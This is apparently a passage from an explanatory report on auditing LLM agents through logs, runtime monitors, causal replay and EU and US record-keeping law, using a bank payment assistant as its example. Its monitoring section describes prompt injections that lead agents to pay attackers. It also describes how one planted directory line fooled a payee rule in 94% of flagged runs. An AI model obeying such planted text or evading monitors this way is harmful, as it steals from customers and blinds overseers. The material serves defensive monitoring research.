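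Despite the low overhead, researchers have done little work on auditing what agents remember. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 88 with auditing its use, and they describe the work on auditing as shallow. Many memory systems don't keep the source of an entry when they store or rewrite it, so an auditor can't trace where it came from.

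### What monitors can do with incomplete logs

A monitor that checks whole sessions against rules depends on the same information. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules in formal logic. They wrote five general rules, each for a different kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules have the form

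□ ∀*a* (risky(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

□ means "always", ∀*a* means "for every action", and ◆ means "at some earlier time". An agent therefore breaks the rule if it takes a risky action that nobody has approved.

In recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the monitor flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The logs contained no approvals, so the monitor treated every risky action as a violation. It flagged 79.2% of the harmless banking runs, because legitimate customers also send money. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

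In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve a particular step, so better extraction couldn't have recovered the missing approvals. The researchers also examined τ-bench, a collection of customer service conversations in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 conversations, the user gave permission before the change. The bank's assistant also talks to its customers throughout a session, so its logs could contain the approvals that a monitor needs.

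The researchers' attack logs also had no timestamps. The bank couldn't check its rent exception with such logs, because the exception covers only one day. To show how timestamps would help, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timestamped logs, with a rule that consent lasts 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an agent to export data 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action after 48 hours.

In another example, only the history distinguishes an honest payment from a theft. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The honest payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while the stolen one goes to a number that appears only in an email. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless banking runs. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees caught 70.0% of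 successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs.

An attacker can exploit how such a rule decides who is known. When the researchers added one line listing the attacker's account, formatted as a directory entry, the monitor accepted the payee in 94.0% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The fix wouldn't help if the attacker could forge the lookup or had taken over the payment service.

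Without an attacker, the weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results, so the bank could test its monitor on thousands of ordinary sessions without noticing that one pasted line could defeat it.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry include 12 fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far to trust the source. The two state fields would show an auditor what the bank's record contained when the assistant paid.

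### Does the logged state explain the action?

A correct log can still mislead an auditor about why a model acted. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that written reasoning can let people inspect part of a process without faithfully showing the model's state. The same is true of a state record that the harness places in the context, since the model may have relied on something else. *Pollard* (2026), which describes software for controlling agents, says that its log covers operations, not the reasons for them. The log also keeps actions that the software blocked, so an auditor could see whether the assistant had already tried to pay and failed.

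The best way to find out is to edit the record, replay the decision and see whether the action changes. This is the test of changing £200 to £500, applied after an incident. Because models can act differently from one run to the next, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends many replays, including a set in which nothing changes. The effect of an edit is then

effect = *P*(outcome | edited) − *P*(outcome | unchanged)

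Suppose the assistant sent the £450 and the auditor suspects the line about pre-approved payments, which appears both in the pasted invoice and in the state record. The auditor replays turn 9 with a simulated payment service, 100 times for each version, and might get these results:

| What the auditor removes | Payments without asking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 |
| The line in the record | 85 |
| The line in the invoice | 86 |
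| Both lines | 7 |

Removing either line alone changes almost nothing, because the other is enough to make the assistant pay. An auditor who removed only the line in the record would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that detects such overlaps with Shapley values, which divide an effect among its joint causes. The line in the record would receive the average of its effect when the invoice line is present (88 − 85 = 3) and when it is absent (86 − 7 = 79), or 41 points. The invoice line would receive 40, and the two add up to the full drop of 81 points when both lines are removed.

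The replays with nothing changed also help an auditor avoid crediting a replacement for a success that happened by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement for it leads to success. But the assistant in this example asks first 12% of the time even when nothing changes. If an auditor tried five irrelevant replacements, the chance that at least one would appear to fix the problem is 1 − .88⁵, or 47%. Even a replacement that does fix the problem may not reveal the original cause. Adding "remember to ask" at turn 8 might prevent the payment no matter what had led to it.

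Replays are still more reliable than reading the text and judging which parts mattered. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document at a time from a search agent's results, then replayed the search from that point. How useful a document seemed on its own did not predict how much it affected the agent. Likewise, the assistant might have ignored the line about pre-approved payments and made the £450 payment because it misapplied the rent exception, even though that line looks like the obvious cause.

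For a replay, the bank needs the exact context and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time the customer complains. According to the 2026 survey, hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services can also prevent an accurate replay from text alone. An edited record may contradict the transcript, so the auditor should check whether the model is reacting to the contradiction. If ordinary code enforces the limit, the auditor can check the payment without a replay by running the code once with the recorded values to see whether it allows the payment.

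### What a state record reveals about a person

The information that helps an auditor can also harm the customer's privacy. A state record might turn a customer's passing remark, "Not sure I recognise this company", into "Customer may be vulnerable to fraud". As with ChatGPT's safety summaries, someone who sees only the entry can't tell how little evidence there was for it. The bank could then use the judgement in decisions unrelated to the invoice, such as whether to offer the customer a loan.

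An explicit state can also improve privacy. If the bank keeps "Ask above £200" and deletes the conversation, it holds much less information about the customer. But if the customer later says the limit was £100, nobody can check what they originally wrote.

### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act will require systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specifically require logs to include approvals, sources or dialogue state, so a log could comply and still leave an auditor unable to explain a payment.

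*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, says otherwise. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires. Organisations must also tell people when a system used for one of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

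These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association. The amending law, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product safety law. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date.

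The bank's payment assistant would probably fall outside these rules. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. If the bank let the assistant help decide who gets a loan, the logging duties would probably apply.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers the bank's records whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Article 15 gives people a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, and Article 17 a right to have data erased, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's highest court held that opinions about a person can be personal data, so "Customer may be vulnerable to fraud" would very probably count.

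Correcting such a judgement is harder than correcting an address, because the bank and the customer may disagree and neither may be able to prove they are right. Article 16 allows a person to complete the data with a statement. The bank could attach the customer's statement, such as "I recognised the company after checking the invoice", to the entry so that anyone who reads the judgement also sees the reply.

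Some US state laws require companies to make judgements about their users. New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243, a similar law, took effect on 1 January 2026, and companion chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington will follow on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

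From 1 July 2027, California operators must also report each year on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Users injured by a violation can sue. The annual reports must not include identifiers, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An operator could detect a crisis and respond without keeping a record of its judgement that the user was in crisis, but it would then have less evidence of what it did if the user sued.

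Newer laws also concern users' ages. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires providers to verify users' ages and then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). These laws mainly target companion chatbots and protect children, so they probably wouldn't cover the bank's assistant. The rules may soon change again, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

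### Correcting and deleting without losing the evidence

If a customer corrects an entry, the bank should update the record the assistant uses and append the correction to the audit log. Overwriting the old value in the log would break the hash chain and hide the value the system used when it made the payment. The bank could limit access to the old value and delete it once it is no longer needed for a dispute.

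The bank can delete a customer's words without breaking the hash chain if the chain doesn't contain them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping sensitive text in a separate, restricted store and putting only fingerprints made with a secret key in the log. If the fingerprints were made without a key, anyone could compute those of likely entries, such as "limit: £200", and look for a match.

The bank must also find every copy. Ding and colleagues note that deletion often removes an entry from one index but leaves summaries and other versions made from it. The links that let an auditor trace a payment back to turn 6 could also help the bank find everything that came from turn 6. But the same links can mean the bank keeps a conversation longer. Shah and Kathrotia say that a system must keep any turn that contributed to a lasting memory for as long as it keeps that memory. If a payment limit stayed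 in force for ten years, the bank would then have to keep turn 1 for ten years, along with anything else the customer wrote in that message.

The bank could reduce this by asking customers to set lasting limits in its app, where the entry contains only the limit. It could also keep approvals for as long as financial law requires but delete entries about suspected fraud soon after the payment is settled. If a customer later complained that the assistant had questioned them unfairly, though, the bank might no longer have the evidence.
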